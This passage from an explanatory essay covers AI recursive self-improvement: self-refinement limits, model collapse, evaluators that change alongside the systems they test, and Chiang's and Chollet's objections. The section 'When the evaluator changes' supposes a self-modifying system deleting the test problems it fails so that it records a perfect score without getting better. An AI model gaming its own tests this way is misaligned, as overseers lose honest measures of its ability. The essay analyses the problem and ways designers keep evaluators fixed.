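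Loops in which a model judges its own work often stop improving after a few rounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its answers, as one example. They also cite work by Jie Huang and colleagues, who found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. If a model gets an answer wrong because it holds a false belief, it may use the same belief to check the answer. Huang's experiments used models from 2023, and later models trained to check their work as they reason may do better, but more checking doesn't add information that the model never had.

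Training on one's own output causes a different problem. Suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts. A model that has learned this frequency exactly then writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and cannot pass it on. Over many generations, the models lose rare facts but keep common ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models degrade in this way when each learns mainly from the one before, and called the effect model collapse.

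However, the damage comes from losing outside information and can be avoided. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models did not collapse when developers kept the original human data and added the model-generated text to it. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero could learn chess and Go entirely from games against itself because the rules reliably determined who won each game. A program can likewise check whether a mathematical proof is correct.

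Tasks without such a verdict are harder. Schaul suggests using many narrow exercises, each with its own reliable score, instead of one test of everything. A separate critic would decide which exercises had been useful after the system had practised them for a while. This is easier than judging every answer, but the loop depends on that one critic.

### When the evaluator changes

A system that could revise everything about itself could also revise its tests. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 test problems. One change would raise this to 65. Another would delete the 40 problems it fails, leaving it with a perfect score. The first change scores higher on the original test, but the second scores higher if each version is judged by its own test. A system that judges itself the second way can keep recording improvements forever without getting better at anything.

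Koch calls the underlying difficulty the evaluative lock. If a system uses its old standard to decide whether to adopt a new one, the old standard still governs the change. If it uses some other standard, someone has to specify that standard and justify its use. In practice, a system can work around this by trying the new standard on a copy of itself and judging the results by the old one.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, describes the problem with algebra. Let U be the operation that updates a system, and D the operation by which the system tells its possible states apart. The expression

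[U, D] = UD − DU

is zero if it makes no difference which comes first. In the deleted-problems example it does make a difference, because the system sorts good versions from bad ones differently after the update. Perrier proves that if a system builds its description of itself, R, out of D, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. Unless those terms happen to cancel, an update that changes how the system tells things apart also disturbs its description of itself. Nothing inside the system may then be stable enough to settle whether the new version is still the same system.

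The proof shows that the disturbance spreads, but not how large or harmful it is. A small correction to a test might change the self-description only slightly. A system that had saved its old tests and an earlier copy of itself could compare the two versions. Perrier notes that existing designs avoid the problem by keeping something fixed, such as the benchmark in systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

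Engineers can let a system's evaluators change while keeping some stability. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, lets its evaluators evolve together with its agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that it does so within limited periods, to keep the scores from shifting too much. Schools similarly revise an exam between years but not while pupils are sitting it. The system still needs some standard for deciding which evaluators are better, and that standard is now the part that stays fixed.

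### Chiang's and Chollet's objections

Some critics doubt that a mind could raise its own intelligence by any such method. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang points out that very intelligent people have not found a way to make themselves more intelligent, so he sees little reason to assume that a very intelligent machine would. He thinks recursive improvement does happen in a civilization, where many people invent tools that help others invent more.

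He also discusses compilers, programs that turn the text a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. A good compiler produces faster instructions than a poor one. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can use it on its own text and get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler still applies the same methods, so using it on the same text again produces identical output, and the improvement stops after one step.

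The compiler can apply its abilities to itself without gaining new ones. It stops improving because its source code, which contains its methods, never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, and the hyperagents also rewrote the code that does the rewriting. Both kept improving for dozens of rounds. Chiang could fairly answer that the language model inside them is fixed, like the compiler's methods, and that the systems have only become better at using an intelligence that people gave them.

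His comparison with people is weaker, because people cannot copy and edit their brains the way engineers can copy and edit a network's weights. That lack of access could explain why people have failed to make themselves more intelligent, and an AI system might not have the same limitation.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always specialized for a particular body and environment, so a better brain in the same surroundings would not be able to do much more. He also noted that most of what people can do depends on language, tools and knowledge that others built up over thousands of years. No single human brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself, and he saw no reason to expect a single machine to do so.

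Chollet accepted that science and technology improve themselves, but thought they do so at a steady pace, because each advance makes the next harder to find. There is good evidence that discoveries become harder to make. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

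Both writers are persuasive about a lone mind working from its own resources, but the systems that have improved so far started with knowledge from human writing, used tools that people had built, and shared results among many agents. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and those copies could in principle form something like the research community that both writers regard as the real source of progress.

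Diminishing returns are the stronger objection. The number of AI researchers can grow as fast as the supply of computers, while the number of human researchers cannot grow much faster than the population for long. This faster growth may or may not make up for discoveries becoming harder. Chollet in effect predicts that r will stay below 1, and nobody yet has the measurements to confirm or refute this. Even if he is right, systems could keep improving for a long time without an explosion.

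### Whether improvement needs a self-model

The bacteria, the optimizer and AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini show that a system can be improved without first understanding itself. The introspection threshold conjecture is narrower. It holds that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it can simulate itself from its own description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could accept all the results above and reply that these systems depend on human-made tests, or improve for a while and then stop.

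The coding agents are mixed evidence for the conjecture. They use a self-description, since they read their own source code before changing it, and they would presumably make far worse changes if they couldn't. Ren and colleagues got most of their improvement from careful reading, which suggests that knowing one's own code can replace a great deal of testing. But the agents get the code from a file and run each new version to find out what it does, so they don't need the kind of internal simulation the conjecture describes. They also improved without any description of the model they run on.

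It is also unclear whether it matters that the code is the agent's own. A skilled programmer can improve a program that someone else wrote, and the agents may be doing the same thing with a program that happens to run them. One could test this by giving an agent its own source code and that of a different but equally good agent, and comparing how much it improved each. If it improved its own code more, that would be evidence that a self-model in particular is useful. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

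"Sustained" is the hardest part of the conjecture to test. Experiments with coding agents have lasted from dozens of rounds to 150, always with a fixed model, so they cannot show whether improvement would continue for thousands of rounds or through many generations of models. The bacteria have kept improving for far longer with no self-model. The conjecture excludes them because a bacterium does not compute its own mutations, but an engineer could build a program that did. The program would copy its own code, make random changes and keep the versions that scored best on an outside test. It would probably improve very slowly, but nobody has shown that it would have to stop.
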